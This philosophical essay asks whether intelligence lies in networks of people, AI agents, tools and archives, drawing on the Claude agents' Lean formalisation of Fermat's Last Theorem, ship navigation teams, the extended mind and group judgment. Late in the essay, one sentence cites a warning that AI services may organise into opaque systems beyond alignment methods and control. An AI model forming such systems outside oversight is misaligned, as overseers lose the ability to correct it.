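# Intelligence as a Property of Networks of People and Machines: The Arguments and the Conditions for Relying on Them

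## What it means to say where intelligence is located

People usually ascribe intelligence to single things, such as a person, an animal or, more recently, a computer program. Some researchers hold that it belongs at least as much to networks, whose members are people, AI models, tools and archives that exchange information while working on a task. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, calling human intelligence "already a collective property, not an individual one". This matters in practice because large teams of AI programs now do work that used to occupy groups of specialists for years, and anyone who wants to test or regulate such a team must first decide exactly what to test.

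### The Fermat proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released the first version of the proof that a computer can check from beginning to end. Dozens of copies of a Claude model wrote it in 11 days. This version has 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

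One researcher, Tianyi Peng, directed the work, and his mathematical input was limited to occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. But the copies followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by three mathematicians, drew on a public library of checked proofs, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. Kevin Buzzard, who leads one of those projects at Imperial College London, compiled the finished code and confirmed that it checks. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", since it only follows the early literature. He was excited that a swarm of AI programs could now turn thousands of pages of that literature into checkable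 form.

The intelligence in this project could be located in the model, in the team of copies, in Peng, who picked the problem, or in Wiles, who found the proof. In early attempts, the copies soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved them onto Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had built for organising such proofs. Much of the difference between failure and success seems to have come from what is, in effect, project-management software, which makes the intelligence harder to locate.

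### The parts and their names

A language model is a program that has learned, from a large body of text, to continue a piece of text. Its lasting knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and whatever it is currently working on has to fit into a limited window. An agent, as AI engineers use the word, is a model that can also act: it runs a command, observes the result and picks its next step accordingly. The software that makes this possible is the scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness". It gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and sometimes other models to work with. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as an equation: an agentic language model is a language model plus a harness.

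In the Fermat run, the scaffold included Prove2Me, which keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements from which it would follow. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how any agent could split a statement and the others could look up which unproved pieces were ready for work.

Lean, the proof checker used in this case, is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, down to the axioms of mathematics. People can miss gaps in a proof. The version that Wiles presented in 1993 had one, and he needed the help of his former student Richard Taylor to close it (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). Lean requires every step, including the obvious ones that mathematicians leave out when they write for one another. This is one reason why Wiles's 129 pages became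 13 million lines. The other is that most of the published mathematics behind those pages did not yet exist in Lean, so the agents had to build it. Such work is slow by hand. A community of volunteers and specialists spent roughly eighteen months on one such project, for a result of the mathematician Peter Scholze (Chen, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*).

Lastly, an archive is a stored record that members consult. Mathlib, the Lean community's library of checked proofs, is an archive, and so is the journal literature. Prove2Me's graph became an archive as the agents filled it.

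### Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

Whether any of these members was intelligent, or all of them together, depends on what the word means. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would fit people, dogs, robots and chat programs alike, without tying intelligence to particular hardware, senses or goals. Theirs reads: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." "Agent" here means anything that acts, which is broader than the engineers' sense. An environment is anything that answers actions with observations and with a reward, a number that records how well the agent is doing. In symbols:

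$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, V is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight in the sum. Nobody can compute K in general, so the formula can serve as a definition but not as a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance but rejects using Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity, to justify giving simpler environments more weight.

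The formula contains only actions, observations and rewards, so two systems that act alike in every environment get the same score, whether or not either has any experience. This is convenient for studying networks because researchers have many ways to measure what a system can do but, as van Duijn and colleagues note, no agreed measure of consciousness in language models. A network might reach its goals very well with no experience beyond that of its human members.

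The definition also implies that one success proves little. The Fermat proof is one goal in one kind of environment, and Prove2Me, which was so important to it, would not help anyone diagnose an illness. Because the underlying model is general-purpose, it is quite possible that the model alone can handle a wider range of tasks than the network, while the network can achieve more in mathematics.

Drexler points out in *Why intelligence isn't a thing* that we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. The two abilities go together in people but are often separate in AI, and in the Fermat run they may even have been in different places. A model's weights change only with further training, so what the team learned during the run (which statements were false, which routes led nowhere) had to accumulate outside the models, in files and in the graph. This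 learning matters more under some definitions of intelligence than others. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents Legg and Hutter's definition alongside one by Pei Wang, who considers adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources the core of intelligence.

### Five claims

Someone who says that intelligence belongs to a network may mean any of the following.

- The dependence claim: no member could do what it does without the others, past or present.
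- The constitution claim: the thinking itself takes place across several members and not inside one of them.
- The group-agency claim: the network has judgments and aims of its own that are not simply those of its members.
- The performance claim: the network can do what no single member, working alone, can do.
- The reliance claim: the network, and not the single model, is what we should assess, trust and govern.

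These claims are easy to confuse. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, and conclude that the accounting system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The example fits the performance claim well enough, but we would need a further argument to show that the system had aims or that thinking took place in the clay tablets.

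Hardly anyone would deny that the agents in the Fermat case depended on Wiles and the mathematicians whose work he built on, since without them there would have been no proof to follow. Yet one can accept this and still hold that those people did their thinking decades ago and took no part in what happened in August 2026, just as a violin maker takes no part in a violinist's performance. The constitution claim is the stronger claim that a record or a tool was doing part of the thinking at the time. Philosophers have argued this about notebooks, and researchers have argued it about the crews and charts of ships. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) extends the argument to AI systems that adapt to their users. A person might accept the claim for Prove2Me's graph, which the agents read and rewrote hour by hour, but reject it for the 1995 exposition.

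Group agency requires still more. The aim of the run came from outside the network, so a judgment is a better candidate for something that belonged to the network itself. On the eleventh day, Prove2Me automatically marked the theorem as proved because every piece beneath it had passed, although no agent had checked the whole. A believer in group agency could call this the network's verdict, while a sceptic could call it a tally. The sceptic could add that the agents treated it as provisional, since one of them told the team to say only "proved on prove2me" until an independent recheck came back clean. Drexler would side with the sceptic. He describes the state of the art in AI as a pool of resources rather than a distinct entity, while granting that the pool can solve a great many problems.

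The September proof gives only limited support to the performance claim, which compares a network with its best member working alone. Anthropic's two accounts of the proof describe no attempt by a single agent with the same budget of about six billion tokens (fragments of words) and as much time as it needed. They compare a team without Prove2Me to a team with it, which is decent evidence that organisation matters to teams. Other experiments have measured more directly whether teams beat individuals.

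When deciding what to rely on, one can accept on practical grounds that intelligence belongs to a network, without holding any view about minds. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) takes as its unit of analysis a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the scaffold, E the operating environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority to the model. Changing the commands open to the model can alter the results while the weights stay the same, so testing the model alone may mislead. The Fermat proof fits this picture, because the reasons to believe it are facts about how it was checked, not about the model. Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, one outside tool confirmed that the theorem was the right one, and a second, independent checker accepted every line. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case,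 and one could draw the opposite lesson from it, that with a good enough checker one can ignore the network and assess only the output.

### Where to draw the boundary

Several of these disagreements depend on what counts as the system and what counts as its surroundings. Legg and Hutter's formula already requires that choice, since someone must separate the agent from its environment before calculating a score. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, also depends on this choice. In one of their examples, taken from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person's stick can count as part of what the person senses and acts with or as another object in the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, if we draw the line through a learning program so that its first layers of processing fall outside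 the agent, quantities such as its best possible strategy can change. Abel and colleagues leave open how agency relates to intelligence.

In the Fermat case, what the system achieved depends on where we draw its boundary. If the system is a single model producing a single reply, it did not prove the theorem. If it is the agents and Prove2Me, it was given a published proof and took 11 days to turn it into one that a machine can check. If it also includes Peng, it chose its own goal. If it includes Wiles and his predecessors as well, it took more than 350 years rather than 11 days, and in August 2026 it was checking its own work.

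Martin and colleagues report that in a second run by Anthropic, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me and with no researcher steering them. In place of the platform, the agents used a shared database and a standard system for merging code changes. So Prove2Me and Peng's guidance were not indispensable. But the second run does not show that they contributed little to the first, because its agents ran on a newer model and started with 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence outline of the proof, and 47 lemmas (auxiliary theorems) from the earlier proof.

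If the answer depends on where we draw the boundary, there may be no fact of the matter. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises this objection against Abel and colleagues, arguing that agency that depends on the observer's frame is a property of the perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. A possible reply is that a train's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, yet it is fixed once we have chosen where to measure from. This reply helps only if some frames are better than others, and Abel and colleagues concede that it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible.

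Control is one such principle. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) suggests that an agent is a physical system that defines and maintains its own causal borders and whose actions originate inside them. By this standard, Prove2Me's graph is part of the same system as the agents, because they kept changing it. The 1995 exposition is outside that system, because the agents could read it but not alter it. Lean is also outside, which is a large part of why its checks are valuable. The standard gives an awkward result for the second run, in which Anthropic put every agent in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet access, and had another program screen each command before it ran. Since Anthropic maintained the team's border, on a strict reading the smallest agent in that run may have been the company and its machines together.

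Abel and colleagues also mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so helps us explain and predict what happens. On this view, where we draw the agent's boundary depends on what we want to explain. On the ninth day a file failed with puzzling errors because two things in Mathlib share the name Gamma, and to explain that we need one agent and one library. To explain why the early attempts collapsed and a later one succeeded, we need the whole team and its platform. To explain why the proof takes the route it does, we also need to include Wiles. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a scaffold moves part of the cognitive work out of the model and into records and procedures, and so changes how intelligent the model appears.

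A more experimental test is to add or remove one part, hold the rest fixed, and count the part as belonging to the system if measured performance changes. Van Duijn and colleagues describe such a case with Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which language models failed to coordinate without explicit steps for reasoning and verification but played reasonably well with them. The two Fermat runs allow no comparable inference, because the model, the scaffold, the supervision and the starting material all changed at once. Even a clean experiment would count too many things as part of the system. Cutting the electricity reduces the score to zero, but few people would say that the power station took part in the reasoning about number theory. Excluding it requires a reason other than the score, which brings back the arguments about control or explanation.

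## Whether thinking can extend across people and tools

A ship's bridge is a good place to test the constitution claim, because the crew says aloud or writes down nearly every step of its work. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how US Navy crews work out where their ship is. Hutchins, an anthropologist, had boarded a ship in 1980 to study the people who ran its steam engines, but the book grew out of a day he spent on the bridge as the ship sailed to Seattle.

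### One position fix

A bearing is the direction of a landmark, in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 040° from the ship, the ship lies somewhere on the line that runs from the lighthouse in the opposite direction, 220°. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. A third line should pass through the same point, but sightings are never perfect, so the three lines usually form a small triangle. A large triangle is a sign that something has gone wrong.

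Near land the crew usually does this every three minutes, in the following steps.

1. The recorder, who stands on the bridge, tells two sailors posted on either side of the ship which landmarks to sight, and when.
2. Each sailor lines up a landmark in a sighting device called an alidade, reads the bearing off a scale driven by the gyrocompass, and reports it over the intercom.
3. The recorder writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.
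4. The plotter sets each bearing on a hoey, a protractor with one long arm, and draws its line on the chart. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water, which the crew can compare with the depth printed on the chart.
5. The plotter marks the position, projects where the ship will be at the next fix, and picks landmarks for it.

No single sailor performs the whole computation that turns sightings of three landmarks into a point on a chart. The sailors at the sides of the ship see the landmarks but do not need to know where the ship is. The recorder handles only names and numbers, and the plotter can work without looking out of the window. The tools also make the computation much simpler. Working out the position from the numbers alone would take trigonometry, but on a chart it takes three pencil lines, because surveyors measured the coast long ago. Hutchins concludes that the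 team is itself a cognitive and computational system, with properties that differ from those of the people in it.

One could object that the team only divides up a job that a single person can do. Hutchins himself reports that one person usually navigates alone in open water, and that a team takes over when the work may exceed what any individual can manage. According to a summary of the case in the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, sailors also rise through progressively harder jobs, so the plotter has probably done most of the others. Because a lone navigator with the same chart does the same thinking, only more slowly, the ordinary fix supports the performance claim more clearly than the constitution claim.

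A breakdown that Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, analysed is harder to explain in this way. A large ship lost its gyrocompass while entering a harbour. The crew now had to measure directions from the ship's bow and correct them with a magnetic compass, so every bearing required a sum:

$$\text{true bearing} = \text{relative bearing} + \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation}$$

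Deviation is the error that the ship's own iron causes in the compass, and variation is the angle between magnetic and true north. Three landmarks need nine additions if each sum is worked out from scratch, but only five if the last three terms are added once and the total is reused. The amount of arithmetic therefore depends heavily on who adds what, and in which order. After a rather chaotic search, the crew settled into a stable division of labour that a designer might have chosen. Conscious reflection explains some of it, but much of it arose because each person adjusted to what looked like a local problem. Hutchins argues that the organisation had discovered the solution before any of its members did.

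This is good evidence that a group can find an arrangement that nobody in it has thought of. It is less clear whether finding it amounts to thinking, since natural selection also produces good designs and hardly anyone says that it thinks. Hutchins has since repeated his broader criticism that cognitive scientists mistook the abilities of a person working with other people and tools for abilities of whatever is inside the person. He also calls the book's account of how such abilities arise "profoundly incomplete".

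### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start with one person instead of a crew. Their first case is the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing the button that turns it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to make it fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that we would count the turning as part of the player's thinking if a brain implant did it, so we should also count it when the computer does it.

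Their second and more famous case concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and walks there too. The philosopher Gertler considers the argument about belief more contentious than the one about processing. One can set out the argument about belief as four premises and a conclusion.

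1. If something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside, then it is part of the thinking. (Philosophers call this the parity principle.)
2. What makes a piece of information a belief is the role it plays in guiding action, wherever it is stored.
3. The notebook plays the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga.
4. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind.
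5. So Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, and part of his belief was on paper.

A natural objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory would. They also imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there.

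They then describe the features that make Otto's case so clear:

- He rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
- The information is available without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure about the last, because people may also acquire beliefs without noticing, for example through subliminal perception.

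### Objections to the argument

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the argument confuses what causes a process with what the process consists of. To adapt one of their examples, the metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, and its bending changes the room's temperature, but the bending happens only in the strip. Similarly, Otto's brain could interact with his notebook all day while all the thinking stayed in his brain. Clark and Chalmers invite the objection when they point out that taking away the external part makes a person less competent, as brain damage would. The same test would count a power station as part of a mathematician's thinking if a power cut made the mathematician less competent.

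But the argument does not need the test, because it rests on the parity principle. The principle also gives no reason to call the power station's supply of electricity thinking, since nobody calls the brain's blood supply thinking, even though it is inside the head. The notebook is different because we do count storing an address for later use as mental when Inga does it.

This answer depends on which processes we would call thinking, as critics have pointed out. One can apply the parity principle in reverse and argue that if storing an address on paper is not mental, neither is storing it in the brain. That sounds absurd, but explaining why requires an account of what makes a process mental. Adams and Aizawa's account is that thinking involves states that have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on paper means something only because people agree that it does. Clark has replied that people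 also think in mental images of conventional symbols, such as Venn diagrams, whose meaning depends on agreement too. I do not think this settles the dispute, since Adams and Aizawa can allow a mind to have some states of this kind as long as it also has some with meaning in their own right.

Robert Rupert disputes the third premise. Human memory has a detailed profile that psychologists have measured. For example, people remember words better when they had to produce the words themselves, and learning a new pairing makes it harder to recall an old one. Notebooks show no such effects, so Rupert doubts that the notebook and Inga's memory belong to one scientific kind. He prefers to say that people merely use tools, even when they rely on them heavily. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, both camps accept this reliance but disagree about whether anything in the surroundings is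 literally part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers would answer that the third premise concerns only how information guides action, and that the two cases match at this coarse scale. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose brain retrieves memories slowly and inefficiently but who still plainly believes things. Rupert's view has the advantage of giving psychology a stable subject to study, a person who carries the same abilities from one task to the next. The two views predict the same behaviour for most practical purposes, which may be why researchers have not been able to decide between them by experiment.

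Another worry is that once the notebook counts, everything we consult becomes part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers use their list of features to prevent this. In 1998 they thought the Internet would probably lack several of these features, unless a person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That exception now describes a great many people with a phone. The requirement of past endorsement would still exclude web pages a person has never read, but Clark and Chalmers have doubts about that requirement. Dropping it would mean that a trusting person with a fast connection already believes much of the Internet, which seems wrong, while keeping it would require them to explain why beliefs acquired unnoticed are beliefs.

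### Integration by degree

Later defenders of the extended mind softened parts of the argument. *From Representation to Enactment* (Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues, 2025) describes three waves of the theory. The first focuses on parity between inner and outer processes. The second holds that tools matter because they complement the brain by doing what it does badly. The third, which is more radical, treats brain, body and surroundings as one system whose boundaries shift with the activity. Second-wave defenders can answer Rupert, because a notebook that worked exactly like memory would be of little use.

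Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, gives the example of actors at the Globe Theatre, who used the stage, props and written plots to keep an enormous number of roles in mind. Following the philosopher Richard Heersmink, she treats the integration of person and tool as a matter of degree, with no single threshold. The dimensions include how much information flows between person and tool, how durable the link is, how much the person trusts the tool, and how much the tool changes the person's thinking. Otto's notebook is near the top of the scale, while a metro map used on a weekend visit to a city is much lower.

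This makes the worry about the Internet less pressing, since a page someone glances at once is only slightly integrated. But a sceptic can accept all these measurements and say that they show how much a person depends on a tool, not how much of the person's thinking happens in it. A scale of integration is still useful, because we can use it to decide which tools to study together with their users.

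Other people can score highly too. Osler mentions long-married couples who reconstruct an event together, each supplying details that prompt the other. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner's memory might hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals. Each of these examples, though, involves extending the mind of a particular person, and there is no such person at the centre of the work on the ship's bridge. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes the theory of the extended mind, which concerns when a resource belongs to an individual's cognitive system, from research on distributed cognition, the tradition Hutchins helped to found, which studies how people and tools coordinate the work. So even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it doesn't follow that a crew thinks.

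### Language models and their notebooks

A language model could play the part of either the notebook or Otto in such an argument. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explore the second possibility with a system called Digital Andy, which answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of his publications into passages and turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. The model's weights don't change, so the model, like Otto, seems to draw on a memory outside itself.

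Smart and colleagues found two problems with the comparison. They asked the system 20 questions, with and without the passages. Without them, the model treated "Who is Otto?" as a question about a Germanic name. But when they told it to impersonate Clark, still without the passages, it identified Otto correctly and answered some other questions nearly as well as the full system. Its training data had evidently included Clark's work, so the external memory was partly redundant. They do not think this defeats the comparison, because a person who can multiply in her head may still use pen and paper, and when she does, her ability to do without them seems irrelevant.

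The other problem is that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model only receives passages that the app fetches. The process starts and ends with the app, so one could equally say that the model is part of the app's extended system. For this reason the paper concludes that Digital Andy does not qualify, although it notes that this is the lead author's view and that the three authors disagree about how much the problem matters. Newer models can decide for themselves when to search, so the objection does not apply to them. The agents in the Fermat run, for example, looked up for themselves which statements were ready for work.

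*Extended Cognition and the Internet* suggests that a machine could be at the centre of an extended thinking system, with people among the resources that extend it. An AI system that sends hard cases to human experts might be an example. This challenges the usual assumption that a person must be at the centre, and Clark's argument that human thinking remains centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it.

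In the more familiar case of a person using a model, some philosophers think the notebook is the wrong comparison, because a notebook returns what its owner wrote, while a model can supply the next sentence before the writer has decided what to say. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, call the result "midtended" agency, which they place closer to forming an intention than to using an instrument. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) develops the idea into a category between creating something intentionally and extending a process with a tool. If this account is right, there may be no clear answer to who wrote a sentence, even with a complete record of keystrokes.

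### A model that someone checks

Otto trusts his notebook without checking it, but a careful person checks a language model's output, because models make mistakes and often sound confident when they do. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a model used well fails the condition of automatic endorsement: "it is consulted, not extended". A careless user who accepts whatever the model produces does meet the condition, so the people with the strongest claim that a model is part of their mind are also the most likely to be misled by it.

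Margondai and colleagues respond by switching to the concept of "AI extenders", a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that does not require automatic endorsement. They then consider what they regard as the practical questions, which are what the combined system achieves and what happens to the person's own skills. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a model whose output someone checks can take part in thinking.

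One defense of the original conditions is that people do not endorse their own memories unconditionally either. Inga habitually accepts her memory unless something seems wrong, but she might hesitate over an address she has not used for years and look it up. A person could have the same habit with a model in areas where its record is good, such as translating a menu, and check it everywhere else. Clark and Chalmers say something similar about other people, whom we may trust in one domain and not in another. This defense works only if people know where a model is reliable, and they can learn little about that from its fluent tone.

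A model is different from its checked answers. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a drug interaction, confirms the answer in a reference work and saves it in a file she uses every day. The file now satisfies all four conditions, including past endorsement, so the doctor's belief extends into it. The model still satisfies only the conditions it satisfied before.

Clark and Chalmers drew up their list for beliefs, not for thinking in general, and the Tetris player does not endorse anything by pressing a button. A model whose output someone checks cannot store that person's beliefs as the notebook stores Otto's, but it might still take part in the reasoning that leads to a belief, by suggesting possibilities that the person then accepts or rejects. Similarly, the plotter on the bridge draws a third line because the first two might be wrong, and this check does not remove the sailors at the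 sides from the computation. Checking therefore counts against the claim that the model is part of one person's mind, but not against the claim that thinking can be distributed.

### When a group has a judgment of its own

The crew has a shared task, but nothing so far suggests that it has opinions. The best argument that groups can have judgments of their own comes from a problem about courts, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, the defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

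| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the judges by majority hold that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but deny the conclusion that follows. This is not especially rare. If each judge were equally likely to give any of the four possible pairs of answers to the first two questions, independently of the others, it would happen in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent.

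To reach a consistent judgment, the court must depart from majority opinion on at least one question. It can vote only on the first two questions and derive the verdict from them, but then it finds the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. Or it can vote only on the verdict and find the defendant not liable, but then it has no consistent set of reasons to give unless it overrules the majority on one of the first two questions.

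List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgments on connected questions like these if it must accept any consistent set of views from each member, treat the members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up another requirement, and the usual candidate is settling each question separately. Consistency matters most to groups that must stand by their earlier judgments. A court that ignored its past rulings whenever a new majority disagreed with them would soon be useless as a guide to the law.

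With three conditions instead of two, a court can reach a judgment that none of its members shares. If each judge rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, every condition passes by two votes to one. A court that reasons from the conditions then finds the defendant liable, although all three judges believe that the defendant is not.

As a sceptic will point out, this judgment is just the result of applying a rule to the votes, and a different rule would have yielded the opposite. List and Pettit agree that the members' attitudes and organisation together fix what the group judges. But they argue that we cannot infer the group's view on a question from its members' views on the same question. To predict what the court will do next, we need to know its record, and knowing the judges' private views may mislead us. On Dennett's view, that is a good reason to treat the court as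 an agent.

Teams of AI models can face the same dilemma. If a scaffold has several models vote on each step of an argument and then on its conclusion, the team may accept every step and still reject the conclusion. Prove2Me did not have this problem, because Lean checked the pieces without a vote and the platform derived the theorem's status from the results. But this also weakens the case for calling the result the network's own judgment, because there was no difference of opinion to resolve.

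List and Pettit require an agent to have goals as well as judgments, and to be able to act on both. If a company's board keeps to a plan after most of its members have privately lost faith in it, the company arguably has a goal of its own. But Peng gave the Fermat team its goal, and the ship's command sets the navy crew's. Neither is therefore a strong example of group agency, even though both did things that their members could hardly have done alone.

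### Knowing and feeling

The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted much of what Hutchins says about distributed cognition, but refused to conclude that systems know things. In his view, a laboratory or a space telescope, with its instruments, computers and staff, can be a single cognitive system that produces knowledge, but only the people in it know the result and can be responsible for it. On the ship, the plotter is the one who knows the position the team has computed. Giere thought that also crediting the ship with knowledge would gain us little and would only tempt us to look for a mind that has it.

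Giere's position is harder to apply to the Fermat proof. Nobody has read all 13 million lines of the formal proof, so nobody knows it the way Wiles knew his own. Giere could answer that Buzzard knows the proof is correct, because he compiled the code and understands what Lean's approval means. This seems right, but it makes knowledge in such cases largely a matter of having good reasons to rely on a process one has not followed. Someone who finds that too weak to count as knowledge might prefer to say that the network knows the proof, but that would be a decision about how to use the word "know" and would not tell us anything new about how the network works.

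Whether a network could feel anything is a separate question. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China, then about a billion, each doing the job of one brain cell. They carry radios and follow simple rules about when to pass on a signal, and together they control an artificial body that behaves just like a person for an hour. Block found it very hard to believe that the nation as a whole would have experiences of its own, such as a pain separate from any its citizens feel. He used the case to argue against functionalism, the theory that having a mind is just having the right pattern of causes and effects.

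Chalmers does not share his intuition, and argues elsewhere that any system with the same detailed organisation as a conscious brain would also be conscious, whatever its parts are. If we replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same work, he reasons, it would be very strange if her experience faded while she went on sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. On this view, a nation of people with radios differs from the chips only in being slower and more awkward.

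We do not need to know who is right to judge whether a network is intelligent. The nation in Block's story answers questions and solves problems as well as the person it imitates, so Legg and Hutter's formula gives both the same score. Clark and Chalmers draw a similar distinction when they argue that beliefs can extend into the notebook but allow that experiences may depend only on what is inside the head. Schneider (2024) argues that many people are becoming nodes in a "global brain" network, and warns that separate AI services may organise themselves into larger, opaque systems that existing alignment methods do not reach. Such a system could be hard to control even if it has no conscious experience.

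## Whether intelligence grows in societies or in single systems

People depend heavily on what others have worked out, which is easier to show than where thinking takes place. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. They collected nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but apparently did not prepare it properly, and both died. The Yandruwandha lived well in the same place. They were probably no cleverer than the explorers, but they had a method of preparing nardoo that nobody was likely to work out alone in a few weeks.

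Few researchers dispute that the dependence claim is true of people. Evans and colleagues use it to make a forecast about AI, and their argument has three premises.

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, not from better individual brains.
2. Language models learn from the record of what people have said and written to one another.
3. AI will develop along the same path as those earlier leaps.
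4. So the next leap will also be social, and will come from people and AI agents working together, not from a single system that outgrows everyone.

If this conclusion is right, laws written to prevent a single all-powerful machine may address something that will never exist, and governments should put more effort into institutions for billions of interacting agents.

### The history of earlier leaps

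The evidence for the first premise comes from primates, language and institutions. Evans and colleagues write that primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge accumulate over generations without anyone having to rediscover all of it, a process the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. Writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions that outlast their staff.

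*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, starts the series even earlier, with the first many-celled organisms. It suggests that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, may arrive as a society of agents that can do more than any one model. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) quotes the essay's description of an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude", a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools.

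The primate evidence is weaker than this suggests. Robin Dunbar's work in the 1990s linked group size to the relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. But when Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017, they found that diet, not group size, predicted brain size. Individual brains also changed during human evolution, roughly tripling in size over about three million years. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua had much the same society around her as he did, but she never learned to speak. Later apes learned some signs, but none came close to the language of a three-year-old child. The human leap in intelligence seems to have needed both a society and a brain that could learn from it.

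Another difficulty is that the biological examples describe separate organisms becoming one. Harvard's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) describes how Agüera y Arcas draws on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that complex cells arose when simpler organisms merged. The ancestors of mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy, were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria can no longer survive outside the cell. The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith, whom Evans and colleagues cite, found that in many of the major transitions in evolution, things that once reproduced independently could afterwards do so only as parts of a larger whole. If AI followed that path, the result would look like a single organism. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city", which assumes that language and writing are better guides than cells, but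 they do not explain why.

Past leaps may be a poor guide to what societies of agents will do. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, points out that groups also produce collective stupidity. Science, for example, seems to yield less for each unit of effort than it used to. Holme considers what would happen if collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly cancelled out. An earlier surplus of collective intelligence would have brought us to our present knowledge, but agents that learned from that knowledge would get stuck about where we are. Holme says nobody knows whether this is the case.

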